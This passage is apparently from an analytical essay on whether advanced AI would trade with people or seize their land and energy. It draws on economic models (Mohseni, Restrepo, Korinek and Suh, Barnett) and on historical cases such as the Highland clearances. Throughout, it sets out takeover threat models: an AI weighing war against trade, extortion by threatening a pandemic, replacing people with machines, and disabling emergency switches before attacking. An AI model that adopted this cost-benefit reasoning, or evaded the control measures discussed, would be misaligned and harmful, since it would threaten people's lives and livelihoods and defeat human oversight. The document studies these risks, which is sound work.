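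Salib and Goldstein think an AI could be far more capable than people and still have reasons to trade. They apply Smith's argument about scarce computing power to an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. Such an AI might pay people in vaccine formulas to look after its servers. Like Smith, they make an exception for energy, since an AI short of it would do better to seize the power stations. AIs might also trade for people's resources alone, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would protect people only until the resources had changed hands. In the long run, their argument depends on people's work remaining valuable, while Hanson's depends only on AIs respecting property.

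They conclude that an AI would have to be "quite powerful, indeed" before attacking became its better option. It would have to face almost no risk of loss in a war, or almost no limits on what it could do by itself. This seems too optimistic. An AI that can win needs only to gain more from seizing people's resources than it loses through the war and the end of trade. If those resources are worth 20 to it, and it would lose 5 in the war and 10 in future trade, it gains 5 by attacking, despite its substantial losses.

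Salib and Goldstein recognize that rights could make matters worse by letting a moderately powerful AI grow rich and strong enough to win easily. They suggest forbidding AIs from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. AIs might also have to disclose how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, since it might cause no immediate harm.

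People could also increase their leverage. An emergency switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky for an AI. So would a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, which an AI might need badly and people could mostly do without. These measures wouldn't deter an AI that could disable them first, though it might have other reasons for restraint.

### What a settlement would leave people

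Barnett defended his view in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom* by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 40% from fighting. Both would do better with any settlement that gives each more than 40%.

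Fearon argues that rational parties sometimes fight anyway because they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other's promises or want something they can't divide. Barnett doubts that these problems would arise between people and AI. He is probably right about indivisible goods, since land and energy are easy to share out. An AI could also correct people's mistakes about its strength by showing what it can do, although it might then lose the advantage of surprise. The problem of trusting promises is harder to solve, because an AI that keeps growing stronger will have less to lose by breaking them later.

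Even if the two sides reached a settlement, it might not be good for people. Suppose the AI has a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 4% of resources. The AI then expects 91.2% from fighting, and people expect 4.8%. Any settlement has to give the AI at least what it expects from fighting, so people can get at most 8.8%. If they held 90% before the AI existed, they would lose about nine-tenths of what they had even under the best peaceful bargain. As in the case of the village and the river, they would be right to accept the bargain even though it would leave them far below their pre-AI baseline.

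Barnett has suggested that people might be well off even with a very small share of the world's resources. That could be true after a long period of growth, but people would first have to live through that period. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, humanity would need around 4% of the world's land just to live on. Farming now takes up about a third. People could learn to grow food on much less, but probably not in the first few years, when an AI that wanted to expand quickly might value the land most. Barnett also doesn't regard a settlement as certain. He has put the chance that a misaligned AI would directly cause human extinction at about 5%, assuming AI transforms the economy this century.

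The reader who raised the pandemic example added that we would normally call some settlements extortion. An AI might offer not to release a virus if people doubled its wealth. Both sides would prefer that deal to a pandemic, but the same AI, or another one, could soon return and ask for more. The law normally refuses to enforce such bargains and punishes those who demand them, which again requires someone strong enough to punish them.

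### Whether AIs could share a law that leaves people out

Hanson's argument depends on AIs enforcing the law on one another, and continuing to do so when the victim is a person. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* tries to explain why they might. Its author at first doubted Hanson and later came to agree with him in part. On this account, law is a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade most of the group, weighted by power, to switch sides at the same moment. Recruiting them is dangerous, since anyone approached can report the plot and has a good reason to.

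AIs that join a majority in robbing a minority may also become victims of a later robbery, because the first makes a second easier for everyone to imagine. Suppose an AI has property worth 100 and would gain 5 as its share of people's property. If the robbery creates a risk of more than about 5% that other AIs will later take everything it has, the AI does better to refuse. This fear and the difficulty of organizing a plot might both restrain AIs that are indifferent to people, since neither depends on kindness.

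The fear is much weaker when the victims are easy to tell apart from everyone else. If AIs all regarded people as a special case, an AI would learn little about its own prospects from seeing people's property taken, and the risk in the example might be close to zero. An obvious boundary also makes it easier for AIs to plot, because each can guess where the others will draw the line without discussing it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* names this as the main danger and suggests that a wide variety of robots and robot-human mixtures would make people safer by blurring the boundary.

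Such a boundary can last a long time. In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced contracts between slaveholders, including contracts to sell people, while enslaved people could not legally own property or make contracts. Race marked the boundary so clearly that slaveholders had little reason to fear being enslaved themselves. In another case, which Salib and Goldstein mention, the Portuguese Inquisition took all the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business in Portugal because they couldn't recover loans to anyone in the Inquisition's prisons. The country lost much of its commercial class, but the seizures continued.

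Salib and Goldstein also observe that people rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires a sacrifice, citing factory farming, which is legal although animals can suffer. They use this to explain why people are unlikely to give AIs rights for the AIs' own sake. The same reasoning counts against the retirement Hanson describes. Once people had nothing to sell, AIs would have to make sacrifices to enforce human property rights and would get nothing in return, as we would if we gave rights to farm animals.

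The number of independent AIs also matters. A single AI that held all the power would need no law to deal with itself, and a reader of Hanson's post objected that people mainly fear such a concentration of power. Many copies of one AI might act together as a single AI. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player in their game, but warn that rights might no longer prevent conflict if an AI could easily coordinate with its copies. They would therefore deny AIs the rights to copy themselves without oversight, to improve themselves, and to have full privacy.

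These restrictions could keep AIs weaker for longer, but they would also give AIs and people different laws. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* says it would be "terrible" to build such a division into the system from the start, because the division would mark out in advance the group that a later majority could exclude. But with one law for everyone, people would lose the restrictions meant to stop AIs from becoming strong enough to ignore the law.

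## The view that trade ends when people's resources are worth more than their work

Law and the hope of future business protect people by giving an AI something to lose if it seizes what they own. How much it must stand to lose depends on what it could do with their land, energy and materials. Several writers on AI expect that it could eventually do so much with these resources that taking them would benefit it far more than buying people's work, even if comparative advantage held perfectly.

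### Trading, leaving alone and taking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) to answer people who expect a far stronger AI to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Some of them add that people could pay the AI for the sunlight they need. Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's theorem and illustrates it with two countries. In Freedonia, ten hot dogs take 6 hours to make and fifteen buns take 4. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries get the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

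The arithmetic counts only hours of labour. Neither country uses any land, so Freedonia would have nothing to gain by invading. Suppose we add land, and Freedonia could cut its work from 26 hours to 15 by farming Sylvania's fields as well as its own. Freedonia would still have a comparative advantage in buns, but trade would save it one hour, while conquest would save it eleven, minus the hours spent on the war.

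Yudkowsky objects that the theorem assumes "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing", whatever else happens. He writes that when Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. He thinks it would be odd if people could use a given amount of sunlight to make more of what a far stronger AI values than the AI could make itself.

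*Comparative advantage and AI* states the same objection more precisely. If two parties can each make something the other wants, they do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone. But the theorem of comparative advantage doesn't rule out that one of them could do better still by killing the other and taking its property.

A reader objected that Europeans did trade with Native Americans. They did, and around Hudson Bay the fur trade lasted about two centuries, because Europeans wanted the pelts that local hunters supplied and had little use for the land as farmland. Further south, where settlers wanted to farm, having something to sell protected Native Americans much less.

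Comparative advantage can hold even after a conquest. If England had conquered Portugal, an English governor could have worked out from Ricardo's figures that the Portuguese should make the wine, but he would also have decided how much of it they could keep.

### When taking pays more

An indifferent AI that could seize people's resources would compare two quantities. Trade brings it what people supply, minus what they keep for themselves. Taking brings it whatever it can make with their resources, minus the cost of getting hold of them. It therefore trades only if

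people's net supply > yield of their resources in the AI's hands − cost of taking them.

Suppose people live on 100 units of land, trade with them brings the AI a net 80, and seizing the land would cost it 50. If the AI could get 1 from each unit, seizing the land would bring it 100 − 50 = 50, which is less than 80, so it trades. If it could get 5 from each unit, seizing the land would bring it 500 − 50 = 450, so it takes the land. Seizure becomes more profitable than trade once the yield exceeds 1.3 per unit. People have a comparative advantage and work equally well in both cases, so the outcome changes only because the AI has become better at using land.

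The cost of taking includes courts, retaliation and distrust from other AIs. At a yield of 5, that cost would have to exceed 420 to protect people, and at a yield of 50 it would have to exceed 4,920. So if the AI keeps getting better at using land, no fixed penalty will deter it forever.

These figures are totals over whatever period the AI cares about. If people's supply and the land's yield come every year, but the AI's losses from the seizure come only once, a more patient AI can have more reason to seize the land. Even at a yield of 1, seizing the land brings 250 over three years, compared with 240 from trade.

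The AI might avoid a fight by offering to buy the land. Seizing it would cost the AI 50, so it would pay up to 50 for a peaceful handover, and people who expected to lose the land anyway would be right to accept. Trade would continue, but people would be selling the land they lived on for at most a tenth of its value to the AI.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses energy to compare trading with a person and taking her resources. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, she uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 she would need to make the hamburgers herself. The AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. The AI's comparative advantage makes this trade worthwhile, but because of its absolute advantage, it would gain a thousand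 times as much by taking the 10,000 joules she used. It could make 500 videos with that energy, while the trade saves it only enough for half of one.

The post then supposes that she can make 100 videos a day and that the universe will last only one more day. It estimates that the AI would try to grab her energy even with one chance in 50,000 of success. That figure assumes the AI would lose almost nothing by failing. If a failed attempt also ended the day's trade, which was worth 50 videos to the AI, the AI would need a better than one in 1,000 chance of success. If the AI owned as much energy as she did and would lose all of it by failing, it would need slightly better than even odds.

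So a huge advantage in production makes an AI reckless only if the AI also has little to lose. Some would, such as the AI in Salib and Goldstein's game, which expects its owner to shut it down. If an AI has large holdings of its own, its chance of winning matters much more than how much it would win.

Strong countries seldom seize weaker ones' resources instead of trading with them, and the post gives several reasons. Few countries are better than another at everything, let alone by as wide a margin as a far stronger AI might have over people. Much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, and an invader would need time and effort to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. Governments also avoid risks, and they have to persuade their own elites and public to go to war. These reasons would apply less to an AI that didn't need the population and had no public to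 persuade.

### Building a better trading partner

An AI that took people's land would lose their work, but it might soon be able to replace that work. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, point out that the argument from trade assumes AIs would lack either the will or the opportunity to replace people. An AI with both could eliminate people and trade with a better partner that it had built. They compare this to people clearing a forest, along with the species living in it, to build houses.

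If the AI can replace people with machines, it can gain by taking their land even when it has no better use for the land than the work people already do there. Suppose people produce 200, keep 120 for food, housing and everything else they need, and supply the remaining 80. Machines that did the same work on the same land, but needed only 20 for upkeep, would supply 180. If seizing the land used up 50, the AI would have 130 left, which is 50 more than people supply. It would therefore gain by replacing them if building the machines took less than 50.

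This also answers Grace's point that killing a skilled worker doesn't give the killer the skill. She is right, but an AI that could build the same skill into a machine would have no further reason to support the worker.

The farmland, fuel and electricity that keep people alive are worth much more to such an AI than the material in their bodies. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote Yudkowsky's well-known version of the argument, that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, this is a weak motive, because all the human bodies in the world weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, while the steel industry produces well over a billion tonnes of steel every year.

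Replacing people also requires machines that can do all the work the AI needs, including repairing power stations and making more machines. An AI that got rid of people before it had those machines would soon run out of spare parts. The argument therefore applies only to an AI with a complete industrial base of its own, but it also implies that an AI without that base has a reason to build it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also doubt Hanson's hope that people would be safe if AIs respected their property. Without stealing anything, a much cleverer AI could sell people addictive substances or trick them into a series of trades that left them with almost nothing. The usual proof that both sides gain from a voluntary exchange assumes that each can judge what it is getting, and that assumption is weakest when one side is far cleverer than the other.

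### What the formal model of taking leaves out

Hall and Waser, two earlier writers on machine ethics, argued that trade and cooperation help with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent AI would tend to behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this holds only while trade is the easiest way to get resources from the places where people live. They call that a reasonable assumption as long as the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

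In the model, an agent that is indifferent to a region exploits it whenever that yields resources the agent can use elsewhere. An agent that cares a little about the region does the same, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose in the region.

They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells, and each cell is 0, 1 or spent. The agent can burn a cell for one unit of energy, which leaves the cell spent for good, and it can use one unit to change a 0 to a 1. It tries to get as many 1s as possible everywhere except in the region where people live, where it doesn't care how the cells are set. Suppose that region has four cells and the rest of the universe has four 0s. Without people's cells, the agent would have to burn two of the 0s to change the other two. It therefore burns all four of people's cells, which gives it enough energy to turn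 all four 0s into 1s.

The cells in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model contain no one who could offer the agent anything or fight back, so the agent can take a cell's resources or leave them alone, but it can't trade for them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can include other agents only if the first agent has some way to predict how they will respond. Tarsney thinks results that rely on such specific assumptions about the environment give only limited support to the claim that power helps with a wide range of goals.

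The conclusion about trade needs hardly any of this mathematics, though. An agent that always picks its best option will trade with people or take their resources, whichever is best for it. The hard part is estimating how much people would contribute, how much the AI could do without them, and how much it would lose in a fight.

### Mohseni's model of a shared stock of resources

In the land example, the AI either trades or takes everything. But an AI could also take most of the land and leave people just enough to keep working. Mohseni models this possibility and compares the resulting deal with people's pre-AI baseline.

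He starts with a fixed stock of resources, all of which people had before the AI. Now people get a share and the AI gets the rest. The AI's technology lets people produce more with each unit, so they can live as well as before on a smaller share. Their welfare rises with what they can produce, but each extra unit of output adds less than the one before.

The AI's output depends on its capability, the share of resources it keeps, and whether people get at least the minimum share that keeps them working and their institutions running. If they get less, each unit of the AI's resources yields only a fraction θ (theta) of what it otherwise would. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. An AI with a θ of 0.7 would lose 30% of its output without people, so its dependence is 30%.

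If bargaining fails, people lose some fraction of their pre-AI welfare, which sets their disagreement point. The AI may also lose something if people can hurt it, but Mohseni mostly assumes they can't.

His first result is a limit on what an indifferent AI would give people. If it keeps everything and does without people, it produces θ times its full potential. If it gives people a share *x* and they keep working, it produces 1 − *x* times its full potential. It gains only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so it will never give people more than 1 − θ, which is its dependence. People gain only if they get more than the share that restores their pre-AI baseline. Both can gain only if the AI's dependence is greater than that share and also greater than the minimum share that keeps people working.

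Suppose the AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. People then need a tenth of the resources to produce as much as before, so trade can protect them only while the AI would lose more than a tenth of its output without them. If it would lose 30%, giving people any share of the resources between 10% and 30% leaves both sides better off. If it would lose 5%, it will give people at most 5% of the resources, with which they could produce only half as much as before.

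The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition. An AI that became a thousand times as capable would produce a thousand times as much both with people and without them, so it would depend on them just as much as before. This supports one of the economists' points, that being outclassed does not by itself make people useless. In Mohseni's model, the exchange ends because the AI becomes better able to do without people.

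Mohseni also uses the result to answer Smith. Comparative advantage means that people add something to the AI's output, so its dependence on them is above zero, but it has to be much higher to protect them. In the earlier example, the person's two meals saved the AI from giving up four of its 1,000 designs an hour, so its dependence on her was about 0.4%. If the two shared all the resources, the AI would give her at most 0.4% of them. Even with a tenfold rise in productivity, she could produce only 4% of what she could before.

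The harm people can do adds to their leverage. Suppose again that the AI's dependence is 5% and people need a tenth of the resources, but they could also destroy 8% of the AI's potential output in a fight. The AI would end up with 87% of its potential if it fought and 88% if it left people 12% of the resources, so it would leave them the 12%. It would have 95% if it could do without them and avoid a fight, so Mohseni doesn't count this as a relationship that benefits both sides, although people would be safe while it lasted. If the AI's potential grew tenfold and people could still do only the same damage, the 8% would shrink to 0.8%, and the AI would no longer leave them the tenth they need.

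### How the AI's bargaining power changes the deal

Even when some deal would benefit both sides, people may not get it. Following the mathematician John Nash, Mohseni assumes that the parties choose the deal with the largest product of their gains, each measured from that side's disagreement point (what it gets if there is no deal). He then weights the gains by bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer.

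Take an AI with a dependence of 40%, and let people again need a tenth of the resources to match their baseline. Suppose 5% is enough to keep them working, and they would lose half of their pre-AI welfare if talks failed. Mohseni's formulas then give these results:

| AI's share of the bargaining power | People's share of resources | What people can produce, compared with before the AI |
|---|---|---|
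| 50% | 16% | 1.6 times as much |
| 85% | 8% | 0.8 times as much |
| Nearly 100% | 5% | 0.5 times as much |

The AI would be willing to give as much as 40% in every row. People fall below their baseline once it has more than about 78% of the bargaining power. When it has nearly all the bargaining power, the AI gives people what keeps them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is better for them. Mohseni proves that this holds even for an AI that depends completely on people.

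Bargaining power can therefore matter long before the AI becomes independent. In one of his illustrations, technology makes resources three times as productive when people use them, so people need only a third as many. The AI's independence and bargaining power grow together. People fall below their baseline at a point when the AI would still lose about two-thirds of its output without them.

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. Some deal would have benefited both sides in 62% of them, but when the AI didn't care about people, the deal they reached benefited both sides in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely any outcome is.

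Competition between AIs would help people for a while. If several AIs bid to work with people, their offers rise until people get a share equal to the winning AI's dependence on them. More bidders can't raise that share further, and it still falls to zero when none of the AIs needs people.

If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A trade union faces the same problem when an employer can hire other workers. The groups with leverage are therefore those that control something the AI can't get elsewhere.

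In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control what the AI depends on, such as the supply of computing power. These people stay above their baseline until the AI's dependence falls to about 8%, while everyone else is already below theirs at 50%. Mohseni finds that this difference comes from two assumptions, that everyone else has less bargaining power and that they have more to lose from a conflict.

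### What Mohseni assumes

Mohseni proves what follows if the AI becomes independent and gains bargaining power, but not that this will happen. He assumes that as an AI becomes more capable, it needs people less and bargains better, people can do less damage to it relative to its output, and they have more to lose if talks fail. He acknowledges that none of these trends is a result of the model.

Growing independence is the most plausible of these assumptions, because companies already try to automate the work they still pay people to do. It could stall if new tasks for people kept appearing, as Tabarrok expects, but those tasks would have to make up a large enough share of the AI's output. The assumption about bargaining power seems weaker, because an AI racing other AIs might be in a great hurry to expand, which would usually get it a worse deal.

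Whether people end up worse off depends most on the assumption that they would lose something if talks failed. Mohseni accepts that people would keep their land even after trade ended if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching anything they have. He expects a worse outcome if the AI's goal is open-ended, because the AI would then want the land too.

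## Whether people's pay would cover the cost of living

An AI that wanted people's land could rent or buy it at the market price, as farmers and builders do now. Even if the law protects everyone's property and nobody uses force, people can lose if the AI's demand raises the price of land and energy faster than it raises their pay. The main question is whether their pay would stay above the subsistence wage, the amount that just covers what a person needs to stay alive. Noah Smith argues from comparative advantage that people would still have something to sell, but his argument doesn't determine its price. Three economic models do, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about the supply of computing power and land.

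### Pay tied to the cost of computing power

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo imagines an economy in which computers with enough computing power can do every kind of work, including physical and social work. He also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless more of that work gets done or its price rises without limit. Food and energy production are likely examples. The amount of other work, such as live music or hospitality, might stay the same while the rest of the economy grows.

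Machines end up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. In his slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo supposes that AI makes bread while people make wine. Only the supply of bread would grow with computing power, so at some point it would become worthwhile to move some of that power into wine. This is consistent with Ricardo's theorem. When one country is much larger than the other, the larger one may make both goods, and its costs then set their prices.

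The cost of computing power sets pay in the same way. Suppose a machine needs ten units of computing power to do a nurse's daily work, and each unit could produce $30 worth of goods elsewhere. A nurse who does the work herself frees those ten units, which adds $300 a day to the economy's output. Employers who compete for nurses will pay her $300, but no more, because above that the machine would be cheaper. If computing power then grows a thousandfold, the economy's output grows about as much, and the nurse still earns $300. A musician whose work nobody has automated earns less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace her, or someone would automate her work. Workers' share of all income therefore falls towards zero, even though their pay does not.

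The example doesn't tie the $300 to the price of food, but Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to. A competitive economy already uses everyone where they add most, so the move can't increase total output. The group's pay equals what it adds to output outside the zone, so it must be at least the value of what the group could make inside. The proof covers total pay, so some workers may still lose. Restrepo expects a sudden drop in pay for people whose last remaining task becomes automatable when computing power is already plentiful.

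The zone would also need land, and Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if land is scarce. Suppose ten workers on ten fields grow 100 bushels of grain, with 60 going to wages and 40 to rent. If AI bids up the rent from 4 bushels a field to 9, a zone on those fields would have only 10 bushels left for wages. The proof would then guarantee each worker only 1 bushel, compared with the 6 each earned before.

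Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and rent together would not fall. In the example they would still total at least 100 bushels, which is reassuring if the workers own the fields and so receive the rent.

### Automation in a race with investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study in more detail how pay changes during the transition. They rank tasks by how much computing each one takes. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs all the tasks and can't easily make up for a shortage of one with more of another.

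While machines are plentiful but can do only some tasks, people do the rest, and a shortage of workers keeps pay high. Once few tasks are left for people, there are more workers than those tasks need. Some people then have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine with the same output earns. This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital, including computers and robots, and L is the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that share is 10/11, or about 91%.

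In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with that much capital, pay rises until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then falls by about 85% before they can do 91%. By the model's formulas, pay peaks at nearly seven times its level before any automation, and the fall returns it to that level. A worker could therefore see decades of rising pay and learn little from it about pay over the next few years.

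More investment delays the fall in pay. With a hundred units of capital for each unit of labour, pay would fall once machines could do 99% of tasks. If some tasks always remain for people and investment keeps pace with automation, pay can rise forever. Under Korinek and Suh's assumptions, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run, so pay collapses if the share of tasks left to people shrinks faster than that. If machines learn to do every task, pay collapses however much society saves. In their simulation, when full automation takes 20 years, pay grows slightly but falls before automation is complete. When it takes five years, pay falls after about three.

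These dates follow from assumptions and aren't forecasts. Models of the near future give much smaller effects. In the extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from the AI developer Anthropic, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs grows faster than it would have.

An extension of Korinek and Suh's model adds a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, which earns a tenth of all income. As machines multiply, each has less of the resource to work with and earns less, until building another is no longer profitable. Investment then stalls while automation continues. In their simulation, pay peaks after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after about 25, even though there are always some tasks machines can't do.

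Korinek and Suh also find that pay could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge. That would take either a law or customers who prefer human workers, and an indifferent AI would not have that preference.

### Land that no investment can increase

Matthew Barnett, who expects AIs to trade peacefully, is much less hopeful about wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he writes the economy's output as

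output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (people plus the AIs that can replace them), K is capital and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together would double output. But nobody can double the land.

Suppose the exponents on labour, capital and land are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed. Output grows only about 500-fold, so output per worker halves, and so does pay. If land's exponent were 0.3 instead, with labour and capital making up the rest, pay would fall to about an eighth. Better technology could offset either fall. In the first case it would only have to double output, which seems easy for an economy with a thousand times as many workers.

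The cost of food is a harder problem. In the first case, the rent on each field grows about 500-fold while pay halves, so a day's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. If a worker used to spend 1% of her pay renting the land that grew her food, that land would now cost ten times her pay. In Barnett's formula, better technology raises pay and rent in the same proportion, so it helps only if it reduces the land needed to feed a person.

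Barnett thinks technology may keep pay up for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the shortage of land and energy would push pay down. In an economy of people alone, hunger would eventually reduce the number of workers, and pay would recover to the subsistence wage. AIs that needed less energy than a person could keep working for less than that wage.

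He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses, not results from the formula. The reasoning for the longer-run guess is stronger because it depends only on land staying limited and machines becoming cheaper to keep than people.

The models' assumptions explain most of their disagreement:

| Model | Supply of computing power | Supply of land | What happens to pay |
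|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Grows without limit | Doesn't limit output | Settles at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker |
| Korinek and Suh, main version | Grows through saving | Doesn't limit output | Rises if investment keeps up with automation, and collapses if machines can do everything |
| Korinek and Suh, with a fixed resource | Grows until investment stops paying | Fixed | Falls even if some tasks always remain for people |
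| Barnett | Lets AIs multiply quickly | Fixed | Probably falls below subsistence in the long run |

### A day's food and a day's work

A rough energy calculation shows how large the gap between pay and the price of food could become. It compares the sunlight needed to grow one person's food for a day with the sunlight needed to power a machine that does that person's work.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
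|---|---|---|
| Energy in a day's food | 2.8 kWh (2,400 kilocalories) | Ordinary human need |
| Sunlight that a field turns into food | 0.1% | Rough figure for a good wheat field |
| Sunlight needed for a day's food | 2,800 kWh | Calculated |
| Sunlight that a solar farm turns into electricity | 10% | Assumes 20% efficient panels over half the ground |
| Electricity from the same sunlight | 280 kWh | Calculated |
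| Electricity for a machine to do a day's work | 8 kWh | Assumes 1 kW for eight hours |

The land that feeds one person could therefore power 35 machines, each doing as much work as she does. If land were the only scarce input, her day's work would be worth the 8 kWh a machine would use to do it, while the land for her food would rent for 280 kWh a day. Her pay would cover about 3% of her food and none of her housing or heating.

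The machine's 8 kWh is the least certain number. A large AI server today can draw about 10 kW, and if the machine drew that much for eight hours, the person's pay would cover 29% of her food for the day. She could afford all of it only if the machine needed at least 280 kWh. Food could also become cheaper. If factories could turn a tenth of the electricity they used into food energy, a day's meals would take 28 kWh. A person competing with the 10 kW machine could then buy nearly three days' food with a day's pay, but one competing with the 1 kW machine still couldn't afford a full day's food.

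The calculation leaves out the cost of building the machines. At present, that cost matters far more than the cost of electricity, which would be about a dollar a day for the 1 kW machine. While chips and robots remain expensive, people's pay can stay well above the cost of the energy their work saves. The result applies to a later economy in which machines build other machines cheaply.

Farmland would also be among the last places to face this pressure. On the same assumptions, and with 5 kWh of sunlight per square metre per day, solar farms on about 2% of the Sahara would generate as much electricity as the world now uses. An AI would bid for wheat fields only if it had used up cheaper sites or needed land close to cities and water.

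### When one AI does the buying

The nurse in the earlier example earned $300 because several employers wanted her. A single AI that bought all human work would not have to outbid anyone. Suppose it needs only one nurse, and two equally good nurses would each accept as little as $50 a day rather than have no work. Like the identical groups in Mohseni's model, they would undercut each other until the pay fell to $50, their disagreement point, even if the AI depended heavily on nursing.

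Mohseni compares this result with Restrepo's, but the two results set different limits on pay. Competition from machines caps pay at $300, while competition from other people can push it down to $50. If all the nurses formed a union, they could raise their pay above $50, but not above $300.

Higher rents can push pay down further. A nurse with a vegetable garden can refuse a bad offer for longer than one who needs rent money by Friday, so if people lose their gardens because AI's demand for land raises rents, they will accept lower pay.

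### Income from land and shares

If the worker in the energy example owned the land that grew her food, about 560 square metres in a sunny place, she could eat without having a job. She could farm the land, or rent it to a solar company for 280 kWh a day and buy food with the rent. With ten times as much land, she could feed herself and also hire 315 machines.

Income from shares could help even more. Suppose the nurse also has savings invested in computing power that pay her $3 a day. If computing power grows a thousandfold and she keeps the same fraction of it, her investments pay $3,000 a day while her wage stays at $300. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) therefore expect most people to live much better even as wages collapse. All three work at Mechanize, which aims to automate work, but their reasoning follows from the same models that predict the collapse. It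 also supports Robin Hanson's hope that people could live on what they own.

That hope depends on how widely shares and land are owned. In the United States, the poorer half of households own about 1% of company shares. Worldwide, the largest 1% of farms cover about 70% of farmland. A young tenant with no savings has only her work to sell, and so do most people in countries without large AI companies. Someone who sold her land before its price had risen much could later be in the same position, and so could her children.

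Restrepo suggests that governments could distribute the income from computing power, either through a universal payment or by treating computing power as a public resource. Barnett also counts on welfare payments and charity, and he warns that people could still lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. If an AI owned itself and kept its earnings, people would have no shares in it to distribute. They would have to live on the rent from whatever land, minerals and other property the AI wanted to rent from them.

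### Horses and Highland tenants

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars replaced them. Growing their feed had taken about a quarter of American cropland, which farmers could then use for other things. Mohseni, citing a 2007 study of American horse numbers by E. R. Kilby, uses the case to show what can happen when a stronger partner stops needing a weaker one.

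At first, machines made horses more useful. The number of horses more than tripled between 1860 and 1915, as railways spread across the country, because horses were still needed to haul goods to and from the station. Their number fell once engines could do that job too. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model follow the same pattern, with a long rise and then a steep drop.

The comparison is limited because horses couldn't own land, vote, learn a new trade or buy anything. Their owners also decided how many to breed, and much of the decline came from breeding fewer foals. The United States still has several million horses, but mostly because people enjoy riding them, and an AI indifferent to people would have no similar reason to keep buying their labor.

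A closer parallel comes from the Scottish Highlands, where people lost land to a use that paid better. From the late 18th century, sheep farmers offered landlords much more rent for the inland valleys than the families living there could pay. Most of these families had short leases or none. Many believed they had a right to stay because their families had lived there for generations, but the courts recognized only the landlord's title. Between about 1807 and 1821, agents of the Sutherland estate moved several thousand people to small plots on the coast and rented the interior to sheep farmers. Officers enforced the evictions and burned some of the houses.

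Property rights were secure throughout, which was why the tenants had to leave. But the county of Sutherland's population held steady, at least at first, with about 23,600 people in the 1811 census and 23,800 in 1821. The families survived on plots often too small to support them, and earned extra income by fishing and burning seaweed to make ash for industry.

Many Highlanders later left for the factories of Glasgow or for farms in Canada, where other people wanted their work. The population had also been growing quickly, so some would probably have left even without the sheep. If an AI bid for land and replaced workers everywhere, tenants could not find work by moving. But modern tenants, unlike those in Sutherland, can vote for rent limits and welfare payments.

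### Data centres and household electricity bills

AI already competes with households for electricity, so bills might show whether it is starting to price people out. US evidence so far is mixed. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024, data-centre capacity in the average customer's state more than doubled, which they estimate made prices about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been.

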